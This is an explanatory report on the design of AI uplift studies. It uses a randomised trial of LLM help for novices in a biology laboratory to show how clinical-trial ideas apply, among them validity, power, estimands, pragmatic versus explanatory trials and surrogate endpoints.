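# What AI uplift studies can learn from clinical trials, education research, human-factors testing and security exercises

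## What an uplift study measures and why its designers borrow from other fields

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much people's performance at a task changes when they have access to an AI system. Researchers give the system to some participants, withhold it from others who are otherwise alike, and compare the two groups' results. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the comparison group usually has a search engine and the ordinary internet. Some studies test whether AI makes programmers or lawyers more productive. Others, run for AI safety, test whether a model could help someone with little training take a step towards serious harm, such as making a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. Researchers can't have volunteers attempt such harm, so they substitute a harmless task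 that requires similar skills.

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself, is cheaper than an uplift study. While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, developers could take the low scores as reassurance. They lost that reassurance in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But such a score doesn't show whether a beginner in a laboratory could get the same advice from the model, recognise it as right and carry it out.

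To answer that, researchers would need to know how a person who used an LLM would have done over the same weeks without it. This alternative is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it for a single person. Researchers can estimate it for a group by choosing at random who gets the AI. The people with and without it then have, on average, the same talent, patience and prior knowledge, so a later gap larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of their keenness for an effect of the model. An experiment that assigns people at random in this way is called a randomised controlled trial. Each of its groups is an arm, and the arm used for comparison is the control.

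### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran what its researchers describe as the largest and longest trial of LLM help for novices in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants took the same four-hour introduction to LLMs, and the researchers then randomly assigned 76 to an internet arm and 77 to an LLM arm. The LLM arm had the internet as well as the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the internet arm from using LLMs.

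The participants worked alone on five benign tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling two DNA constructs (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these tasks model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a protocol themselves and pick the right reagents from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Assessors scored the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

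Before the trial began, the researchers named one primary outcome, which was completing the three middle tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%).

Two common measures combine such a pair of rates into one number. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 0.79. The risk difference is the first rate minus the second, here minus 1.4 percentage points. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness.) The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same result. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by just 1.5 but adds twenty. Anyone worried about misuse needs both, since the ratio measures how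 much the AI changes one person's chances, and the difference multiplied by the number of people trying gives the expected number of extra successes.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.79, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.24 to 2.62. LLMs could therefore have cut novices' success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half, but the trial is evidence against very large effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of this trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result is some way short of a fivefold uplift.

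A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Researchers define it by specifying whose outcomes count, which treatments they are comparing, how they measure the outcomes, and how they handle people who drop out. Hong and colleagues analyzed everyone in the arm they were assigned to by lottery, and counted dropouts as failures. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered the LLM, whether or not participants use it. A per-protocol analysis includes only participants who followed the study's rules, which in this trial mainly meant attending at least 35 sessions.

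The choice of analysis can determine whether a result is statistically significant. In the cell culture task, the intention-to-treat success rates were 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% without, with a P value of 0.059 (the probability of a gap at least that large in the LLM arm's favour if LLMs made no difference). Among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value was 0.025. Only the second P value is below the conventional cut-off of 0.05. But the second analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people who stick with a frustrating task when they have an LLM may differ from those who stick with it when they don't.

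### What the low completion rates did to the trial

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants. When the outcome is success or failure, power also depends on how many participants succeed, and the Active Site plan went wrong on this point.

Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 53% of the internet arm and 58% of the LLM arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% at cloning, and 42% and 63% at virus production. If success at each task were independent of the others, about 13% and 31% would complete all three. They assumed instead that people who were good at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production, which raised the estimates to 18.8% and 40.4%. A study needs about 75 people per arm to detect a gap that wide with 90% power. Subject-matter experts and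 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave lower estimates in a survey, but these were still far too high.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet arm | LLM arm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% (about 14 people) | 40.4% (about 31 people) |
| Survey forecast | 12.0% (about 9 people) | 27.0% (about 21 people) |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

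Cell culture results were close to the planning figures, but cloning results were far below them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 12 of the 77 people in the LLM arm (16%) produced the correct DNA, compared with a planning figure of 85.5%.

Hong and colleagues later calculated the trial's power using the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. It was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling the odds here means a success rate of about 12%, and tripling them means about 17%. The trial would therefore have missed an AI that nearly doubled the number of novices who finish roughly two times in three. Detecting that effect with 90% power would take about 440 people in each arm, by the standard approximation for comparing two proportions.

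The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLMs multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is best read as a hint, because they chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates and the range includes no effect. A finer count of the steps people reached also leaned towards the LLM arm. The trial found no significant difference in completion, but only nine people finished, which is too few to conclude that LLMs do not help novices.

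### Four kinds of validity

Low power is only one reason a trial's results can be misleading. Researchers commonly sort these reasons using four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook on experiments by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

Construct validity is the degree to which a study's measures correspond to what one wants to know. A written theory test, for example, has poor construct validity as a measure of driving. In biology, the choice of construct can change a study's main result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the Active Site paper, compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This result is compatible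 with the Active Site ratio of 0.79 for finishing the work at the bench, because answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out are different constructs. The Active Site tasks also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so success at them shows bench skill but not the ability to run such a project alone.

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference between the arms. If half the control group used a chatbot at home, the gap would shrink and no longer reflect the effect of access to AI. In Active Site's exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them changed no conclusion. The researchers could not hide from participants which arm they were in, and expecting help may itself change how people behave.

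External validity is about whether the effect holds for other people, places and versions of the treatment. A trial with law students may not describe practising lawyers. Active Site's volunteers came from the Boston area, and half of them were from biological fields. They had also had only those four hours of training with LLMs. METR points out that a trial like this measures a model's capability and its users' skill together: 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded a single image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. More practised users could get more out of the same models. (It is not certain that they would, since the participants who used LLMs most did no better at cell culture.)

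The last kind, statistical conclusion validity, is whether there is enough data to support the claim. Three heads in four tosses is poor evidence that a coin is biased. Similarly, when only nine of 153 people finish, the result is poor evidence about anything but a large effect.

### A trial of mid-2025 models

At the start, the LLM arm used o3 and other OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. All of these models are now well behind the frontier. No randomised wet-laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models has been found.

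The nearest thing is a reanalysis of the old data by Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They went through the LLM arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and the right method of joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer. Only 29 people had both choices right in their last attempts, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, and bad advice from the models contributed to it. The 41% is probably higher than novices in general would achieve with the right choices, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poor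 prompts, and they conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it requires novices to work with the newer models in a laboratory.

METR estimates that the Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models launched while it ran. Designers can run few trials this slow and expensive, so they have good reason to look for mistakes that other fields have already made.

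### Where older practice helps and where it is thin

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a RAND-led study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 16 practitioners what had gone wrong, or nearly wrong, in their own uplift studies. They grouped the answers into nine challenges and rated how far older trial practice already covers each one. They judged the standard remedies largely adequate for four challenges. In their judgment, another four have precedents in earlier trials but the usual remedies fall short, and the ninth has weak precedents or none.

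| Challenge | Validity at risk | Cover from older trial practice |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring with simplified tasks that represent only some routes to the outcome | Construct | Largely adequate |
| Recruiting the people the question is about | External | Largely adequate |
| Documenting methods despite commercial and security secrecy | External | Largely adequate |
| Interpreting results across models and over time | External | Largely adequate |
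| Choosing a control condition when AI is part of everyday tools | Construct | Precedents, inadequate remedies |
| Participants' uneven and changing skill with AI | Internal, external | Precedents, inadequate remedies |
| Interference, when arms share tips or controls use forbidden AI | Internal | Precedents, inadequate remedies |
| Expectancy, when participants know they have AI | Internal, external | Precedents, inadequate remedies |
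| Intervention fidelity, when the model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Weak or absent precedents |

Copying from medicine is most likely to go wrong with the middle group, where a remedy exists but depends on a condition that no longer holds. One interviewee compared LLM trials with drug trials. If researchers withhold an experimental drug from the control group, those participants probably cannot get it elsewhere, whereas almost anyone can open a chatbot. Blinding participants also fails, because they can tell whether they are using an LLM or a search engine, while a sugar pill can pass for a drug. Researchers can still blind the people who score the work, as Active Site did, which removes the effect of the assessors' expectations but not of the participants'.

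Intervention fidelity, the ninth challenge, means that participants receive the treatment the study describes. A pill's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight without telling anyone. One interviewee had seen what was supposedly the same model begin to refuse far more requests. If a change reaches only some participants, it undermines the comparison. If it reaches the whole arm at once, the comparison may still be valid, but the study then estimates the effect of a changing system over a particular period. Active Site's trial is a mild case, and openly reported. Models were added during the trial, so it estimates the effect of access to whichever frontier models were available on a given day that summer.

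The ratings should be read with some caution. Of the 53 people Paskov and colleagues approached, 16 took part, nearly all of them in the United States and only one at an AI company. Two of the researchers assigned the ratings and a third settled disagreements, a process they call structured judgment. More importantly, the ratings measure how new a problem's cause is, not how much damage the problem does. Recruitment gets the mildest rating, even though the researchers acknowledge that nobody can recruit the malicious actors whom misuse studies are about. The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample, recruiting a better one, doesn't work in those studies.

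Statistical power is also missing from the nine. Paskov and colleagues left out statistical conclusion validity because the practitioners they interviewed complained about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not about estimating them. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when Active Site's participants were still working in the lab and nobody knew how few would finish, so practitioners might well answer differently now.

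*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) is a second attempt to organise the borrowing. Its 33 guidelines draw on software engineering, economics, the clinical and health sciences, and psychology. They rest on the four kinds of validity and a fifth principle, transparency, which means that other people should be able to check and repeat the work. Under one of the stricter guidelines, researchers should require a P value below 0.005, instead of the customary 0.05, for new causal claims about AI. Applying a two-sided test at that level to Active Site's planned comparison would roughly double the number of participants needed.

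The most useful item for a reader may be a template for stating results by population, task, kind of AI access, comparison and period. In that form, the Active Site finding is that among novices attempting three laboratory tasks over eight weeks, completion was 1.4 percentage points lower for those assigned to mid-2025 LLMs than for those assigned to the internet alone, with wide uncertainty. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines makes studies better.

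Its list of source fields also omits some that have worked on very similar problems for decades. Clinical trials, which are on the list, test whether patients do better with a treatment than they would have without it. Education researchers study what learners can still do once help is withdrawn, and which learners the help suits. Usability tests of medical devices are used to find where ordinary users make errors that could injure someone. Simulation-based assessment in medicine and aviation is meant to establish whether someone who performs well in a simulation can be trusted with a real patient or aircraft. Military and security exercises test how a plan fares against opponents who may be free to choose their own moves.

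## Explanatory and pragmatic trials: whether AI can help, or whether it does

Researchers run an explanatory trial to find out whether a treatment can work under favourable, controlled conditions, usually to test an idea about how it works. They run a pragmatic trial to find out whether choosing the treatment helps under ordinary conditions of use. The terms come from the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*. They thought most trials of their day were badly conceived because the researchers had not decided which of these questions they were asking.

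### One pair of treatments, two trials

Their example concerns a cancer that doctors can treat with radiotherapy alone, or with radiotherapy after a 30-day course of a drug meant to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains that when to start radiotherapy in the control arm depends on the purpose of the trial. A researcher testing whether the drug sensitises tumours has to delay it until day 31, so that both arms receive radiation at the same point and differ only in the drug. A doctor choosing between the treatments needs a control arm that starts radiotherapy at once, because nobody would make patients wait 30 days without giving them the drug.

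The two trials can favour opposite treatments. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiotherapy controls the tumour in 60% of patients if it starts immediately, 45% if it starts after a month's wait, and 55% if it starts after a month of the drug. The explanatory trial compares the drug with the wait and shows that the drug works. The pragmatic trial compares the drug with immediate radiotherapy and shows that patients do better without the drug. Both results are correct, but a doctor who prescribed the drug because of the explanatory trial would control the tumour in five fewer patients per hundred than one who started radiotherapy immediately.

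Designers of uplift studies make the same choice when they decide what the control arm may do. In the Active Site trial of laboratory novices, both arms took the LLM training, and neither could post on a forum, send a message or email an expert. Like the delayed radiotherapy, these rules isolate one difference between the arms, in this case access to the LLM. But a real novice without an LLM could ask a friend who works in a laboratory. If human advice can stand in for an LLM's, the trial may overstate how much an LLM helps people who are free to ask others.

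Blinding also depends on the question. In 1781 Franz Mesmer, who claimed to heal people by "animal magnetism", proposed comparing his patients with patients under orthodox doctors, with everyone aware of who was treating whom. A royal commission ran a blinded test instead and found no evidence that the magnetism existed. Mesmer's comparison would have measured everything his treatment did for patients, including the effect of his powers of suggestion. Participants in an uplift study who know they have an LLM may persist longer because they expect it to help. That is a nuisance to a researcher who wants to isolate the value of the model's advice. In a pragmatic trial it is part of the effect, since real users also know what they are using. (The disappointment of people who land in the internet arm is a different matter. A novice who never entered a lottery would not feel it, so it distorts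 the answer to either question.)

One of Schwartz and Lellouch's proposals does not carry over to AI. They reasoned that if two treatments work equally well, it does not matter which one a doctor picks, so a pragmatic trial only has to guard against recommending the worse one. According to the James Lind Library, guarding against only that error cuts the required sample by more than half, although trialists seem never to have adopted the idea. For a developer deciding whether to restrict a model, the choice still matters when uplift is zero, because restrictions get in the way of legitimate users. The developer needs to know roughly how large the uplift is, and the smaller sample can't show that.

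### Nine design choices on a scale from 1 to 5

Few trials are wholly explanatory or wholly pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) divides trial design into nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). A design choice scores 5 when it closely matches usual care, the ordinary practice to which the results will apply.

The first four domains cover who may take part (eligibility), how researchers find them (recruitment), where the trial happens (setting), and what staff and resources support the treatment (organisation). The next two cover how much freedom people have in delivering the treatment and how hard the researchers push participants to keep to it (flexibility). The last three cover how intensively researchers measure participants (follow-up), how much the primary outcome matters to participants, and whether the primary analysis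 includes everyone's data.

A trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, shows how the scoring works. General practitioners usually diagnose the condition, but the trial required a senior hospital specialist to confirm each patient's eligibility, so Loudon and colleagues suggest a 2 for eligibility. A low score is not a fault. The designers first state the trial's purpose, then score the design and change whatever does not suit that purpose. The scores do not measure bias, which needs separate tools.

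*The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely 19 experienced raters agreed when each scored up to 15 trial protocols. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when scores depend on the rater and 1 when all raters agree. Among 12 raters who scored the same ten protocols, the correlation was 0.89 for eligibility and above 0.65 in seven of the nine domains. It was lower for recruitment (0.60) and flexibility of adherence (0.57), with intervals from about 0.1 or below to 0.88. Among the seven raters who scored all 15 protocols, agreement on adherence fell to 0.24.

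The evidence that the scores track pragmatism is weaker. Two of the researchers had sorted the 15 trials into more pragmatic and more explanatory, and the team tested how well each domain's scores reproduced that sorting. The results ranged from 0.57 for organisation to 0.75 for primary outcome, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and every 95% interval included 0.5. Describing this validity as "reasonable" somewhat overstates it. But outsiders reading protocols alone had a harder task than the tool's intended users, who score a trial they are designing themselves and can discuss it.

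### Scoring the Active Site trial

Scoring a trial with PRECIS-2 requires a definition of usual care, and uplift studies have no ready-made equivalent. A workable substitute is the situation that worries a risk assessor, in which a novice attempts this kind of laboratory work alone, with whatever LLMs are publicly available. This report's author assigned the scores below by comparing Hong and colleagues' account of their trial with that situation.

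| Domain | Score (author's own) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | Anyone with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience could join, but only people free for 20 hours a week did, and they had no harmful aim |
| Recruitment | 1 | Advertisements, hourly pay and a completion bonus brought people in, whereas real users start on their own initiative |
| Setting | 1 | Everyone worked at one site, in a fully equipped laboratory |
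| Organisation | 2 | Participants had LLM training, models without safety classifiers, stocked reagents and DNA sequencing results within 24 hours, but no technical instruction |
| Flexibility: delivery | 4 | The LLM arm chose its own models and prompts, but only on study devices and in study hours |
| Flexibility: adherence | 3 | Nobody had to use the LLM much, but pay rewarded attendance |
| Follow-up | 1 | Software logged chats, searches and screen time, and participants filled in surveys |
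| Primary outcome | 2 | Success meant real laboratory products, but from separate tasks that stand in for a whole project |
| Primary analysis | 5 | All 153 people counted, including those who dropped out |

Another rater could reasonably score several of these a point higher or lower, and could differ by more on adherence, where published agreement between raters is poorest. The scores would also change with a different target. For example, the setting would score much higher for a well-funded group with its own laboratory.

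The trial is close to the explanatory end in its setting and close to the pragmatic end in its delivery and analysis. Such mixtures are normal, and Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* that researchers rarely score all nine domains of a trial at 1 or all at 5. An average would therefore be of little use, but the individual scores help in interpreting the result. The supplied laboratory and unfiltered models made the work easier than it would be outside, so the completion rates probably overstate what novices could manage alone. But participants had little training and used the models as they liked, which lowered the measured uplift because many got less out of the LLMs than they might have. The small difference between the arms therefore shows neither that LLMs can't help a novice nor how much they help at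 home.

### Estimands: deciding what to do about refusals, non-use and dropouts

PRECIS-2 describes a trial's design but does not define the quantity the trial estimates. Drug researchers define that using the estimand framework in E9(R1), a 2019 guideline addendum from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Researchers specify the population, the treatments, the outcome and the summary that compares the arms, such as a difference in success rates. They also specify how they will handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and either change what the outcome means or make it impossible to measure.

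Take a diabetes trial in which a patient on placebo gets so much worse that her doctor gives her a second drug, and her blood sugar falls. The framework offers five ways to deal with her:

- Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers use her final reading regardless.
- Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what it would have been without the second drug.
- Under a composite strategy, they count needing the drug as a failure.
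- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, they use only her readings from before she took it.
- Under a principal-stratum strategy, they compare only the kind of patient who would not need the second drug in either arm. Nobody can observe directly who those patients are, so this takes further assumptions.

The treatment-policy strategy estimates how patients fare after being prescribed a drug, given that other drugs exist, while the hypothetical strategy estimates something closer to the drug's own effect.

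A refusal by the model is one intercurrent event in AI trials. If researchers give participants the public version of a model and count all outcomes regardless of refusals, they estimate the effect of the product together with its safeguards. A developer worried that users will get round the safeguards wants the hypothetical estimate, which is the effect if the model answered. Researchers can get this from a separate arm with the safeguards off. Deleting the refused conversations won't produce it, because the model may have turned away the people who asked the most specific questions. By running its LLM arm without safety classifiers, Active Site made much of the choice between these estimates when it defined the treatment.

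When control participants use AI despite being told not to, researchers face the same choice as with the second diabetes drug. If they keep the Active Site trial's four occasional AI users in the internet arm, they measure the effect of official access when some people find AI anyway. If they want to compare AI with no AI, they have to estimate how those four would have done without it. The better comparison depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. For example, a company that wants to know what its new model adds when rival models are already public may not want an AI-free control arm.

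Active Site's plan used two strategies for people who dropped out. For the main success rates, Hong and colleagues used a treatment policy strategy, which in practice meant counting dropouts as failures. For the speed of success, they used a hypothetical strategy, which included each dropout's record up to the day of leaving and assumed that he or she would otherwise have progressed like those who stayed. On that basis, the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, averaging 33 days against 39 over the first 53 days of the study. The assumption is optimistic if the people who left were the ones making no progress.

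Non-use is the hardest of these events to handle. Two people in the LLM arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools, and others barely used them. The treatment-policy strategy keeps all of them in the analysis. Estimating the effect among people who use the AI requires either a selected sample or an extra assumption, and either can bias the estimate.

### What the two cell-culture results estimate

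A per-protocol analysis leaves out participants who didn't follow the trial's protocol. Schwartz and Lellouch's pragmatic and explanatory approaches differ on whether to do this. Under the pragmatic approach, researchers keep patients who stop treatment in the analysis, because patients stop treatment in real life too. Under the explanatory approach, researchers leave them out because they were unsuitable for the treatment to begin with. The pragmatic view prevailed after a trial of the drug anturane in heart patients. The results submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration left out a number of patients, and the finding lost its statistical significance when a statistician put them back. Regulators now expect an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes such patients, even for explanatory trials.

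In the Active Site trial, only one of the two analyses of the cell-culture task reached conventional statistical significance. The bottom row of the table shows the people who account for the difference between the analyses.

| Cell culture | Internet arm | LLM arm | Gap (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
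| Per-protocol | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 1.28 |
| Left out | 2 of 12 | 2 of 13 | | |

The per-protocol analysis removed 25 people, split almost evenly between the arms, and 21 of them had failed. Both success rates rose, but the ratio between them hardly changed, so the change in statistical significance isn't evidence that LLMs work much better for committed people.

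The full result estimates that if a hundred novices like these were given LLMs, about 14 more of them would culture cells successfully, even though some would give up. The per-protocol result estimates a gain of about 17 in a hundred among novices who keep attending. That estimate holds only if the same kinds of people stayed in both arms, which equal numbers of dropouts can't guarantee. It also doesn't measure the effect of heavy LLM use, because participants qualified if they had used the study's tools at least once and either attended at least 35 sessions or finished all five tasks.

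### From the effect of an offer to the effect on users

The other route keeps everyone in the analysis and adds an assumption. Suppose that being offered the AI makes no difference to people whose use of it does not change. The whole gap between the arms then comes from the people whom the offer turned into users, and dividing by their share of the group gives the effect on each of them:

effect among users = effect of assignment ÷ (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

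For cell culture in the Active Site trial, 75 of 77 people in the LLM arm (97.4%) used the tools, and four of 76 controls (5.3%) reported using AI. Adjusting for this 92.1-point difference in take-up raises the gap between the arms from 13.6 points to 14.7. The correction is small because nearly everyone kept to their assigned arm. It is also crude, because it counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a regular user.

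When take-up is low, the same division can produce an implausible figure. In an invented example, a university offers an AI course assistant to a random half of its students. Those with the offer score 3 points lower on a 100-point exam, but only 15% of them use the assistant, and nobody in the other half can. Dividing 3 by 0.15 gives a fall of 20 points per user, or roughly two letter grades, which is an enormous loss from an optional study aid.

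The calculation attributes the entire fall to the 15% of students who opened the assistant. That is wrong if the offer also affects students who never open it, for instance by encouraging them to put off work because help will be there later. Dividing by 0.15 also multiplies any error in the original estimate by nearly seven, so if chance accounts for one of the 3 points, it accounts for almost seven of the 20. Even an accurate figure would describe only the students who took up the offer, who may have been struggling already. The 3 points are still an estimate of the effect of offering the assistant, subject to the original uncertainty, but the 20 points are better read as a warning that one of the assumptions is wrong or that the estimate is noisy.

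### Does misuse assessment need a third target?

A pragmatic trial estimates the average gain for ordinary users, while an explanatory trial estimates the treatment's effect under favourable conditions. Someone assessing misuse may want neither estimate. If most of the danger comes from a few able and patient people, what matters is what a capable, determined user could achieve with AI and how much of that they could achieve without it. The average gain among novices, some of whom barely use the chatbot, could be close to zero even if such a user gains a lot. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

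A defender of the older scheme can reply that an explanatory trial with trained users comes close. In explanatory trials, medical researchers may test patients beforehand and exclude those who don't take their medicine, give the highest safe dose, and monitor everyone closely. An equivalent AI trial would recruit able people, train them for weeks instead of four hours, drop those who still use the models poorly, switch off the safeguards, add specialised tools and pay well for success. The control arm would need equally thorough training in working without AI, or the trial would also measure the effect of the training.

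I find this reply mostly persuasive as far as capability goes.

The estimand framework can express the target without a third attitude to trial design. The population is trained and persistent people, the treatment is the best AI available, and the summary can be the gap between the arms' top tenths instead of their averages. Whether the training would improve results is an open question. Within Active Site's LLM arm, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high for each standard step up in use, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, and participants chose how much to use the models.

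Even a well-run trial of this kind can't estimate the best that anyone could do, though it can estimate how well the top tenth would perform. If one person in a thousand has the talent to succeed with AI, an arm of 77 people has about a 7% chance of including such a person. Very able participants may also succeed without AI, which would make the measured uplift small even though the danger is not. Researchers should therefore report the success rate with AI as well as the difference between arms. Determination is harder for a trial to supply than skill, because pay can keep people coming to a laboratory for eight weeks but can't give them a motive of their own or make them willing to spend years on a project.

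## Surrogate endpoints: when an intermediate result stands in for the real one

The harmless tasks in a misuse study stand in for the outcome that matters most, which is whether somebody causes harm. Medical researchers make a similar substitution when they measure cholesterol instead of waiting years for heart attacks. They call such an easily measured substitute a surrogate endpoint. About 60% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the past two decades relied on one, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026).

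For a surrogate to be good, the treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the real outcome. A measure can correlate strongly with the real outcome without meeting that condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of patients without them. A drug cuts the share with frequent irregular beats from 80% to 20%. If the drug does nothing else, and the irregular beats cause the extra deaths, mortality falls from 8.4% to 3.6%. But if the drug also adds six percentage points to every patient's risk by some other route, mortality rises to 9.6%. In both arms of the trial, patients with frequent irregular beats still die at a higher rate, and the drug still suppresses those beats, but it kills more patients than it saves. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

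### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the late 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the hypothesis behind the trial of that name (CAST): suppressing the extra beats would improve survival.

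The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress. Everyone in the trial had therefore already responded well on the surrogate. Each patient had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The researchers assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 total deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo over an average of ten months.

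| Deaths in CAST | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused nearly five extra deaths for every hundred patients, and the researchers ended the treatment early. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the researchers could not explain why in their final report.

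A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can overlook such a result when they concentrate on the surrogate. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 2 of the 24 patients examined on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias in the sixth week, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo. These counts left out everyone who had died by then, which was 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide and 1 of the 47 who started on placebo. The trial's researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and added that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

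CAST does not show that suppressing arrhythmia harms every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Evidence that a surrogate failed, like evidence that it worked, applies to the kind of patient and treatment studied.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. A measure is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. He turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Let Z be the arm a patient is in, S the surrogate, and λ(t) the rate at which patients who have not yet reached the real outcome reach it at time t. If the real outcome is death, λ(t) is the death rate among those still alive. Leaving out the notation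 for each patient's earlier history, the conditions in *Informed decision‐making* are:

- **Full capture:** λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Once the surrogate is known, the arm adds no information about the real outcome.
- **Prediction:** λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The surrogate carries information about the real outcome.
- **Effect on risk:** E[λ(t | S) | Z] ≠ E[λ(t | S)]. The treatment changes the surrogate in a way that changes the average risk.

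The invented heart drug meets all three conditions if it acts only on irregular beats, because 10% of patients with frequent irregular beats then die in either arm. If the drug also raises the risk of death by six percentage points, 16% of these patients die with it and 10% without it, so full capture fails.

Requiring a surrogate to capture a treatment's full effect on the real outcome is demanding, since most treatments do more than one thing. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

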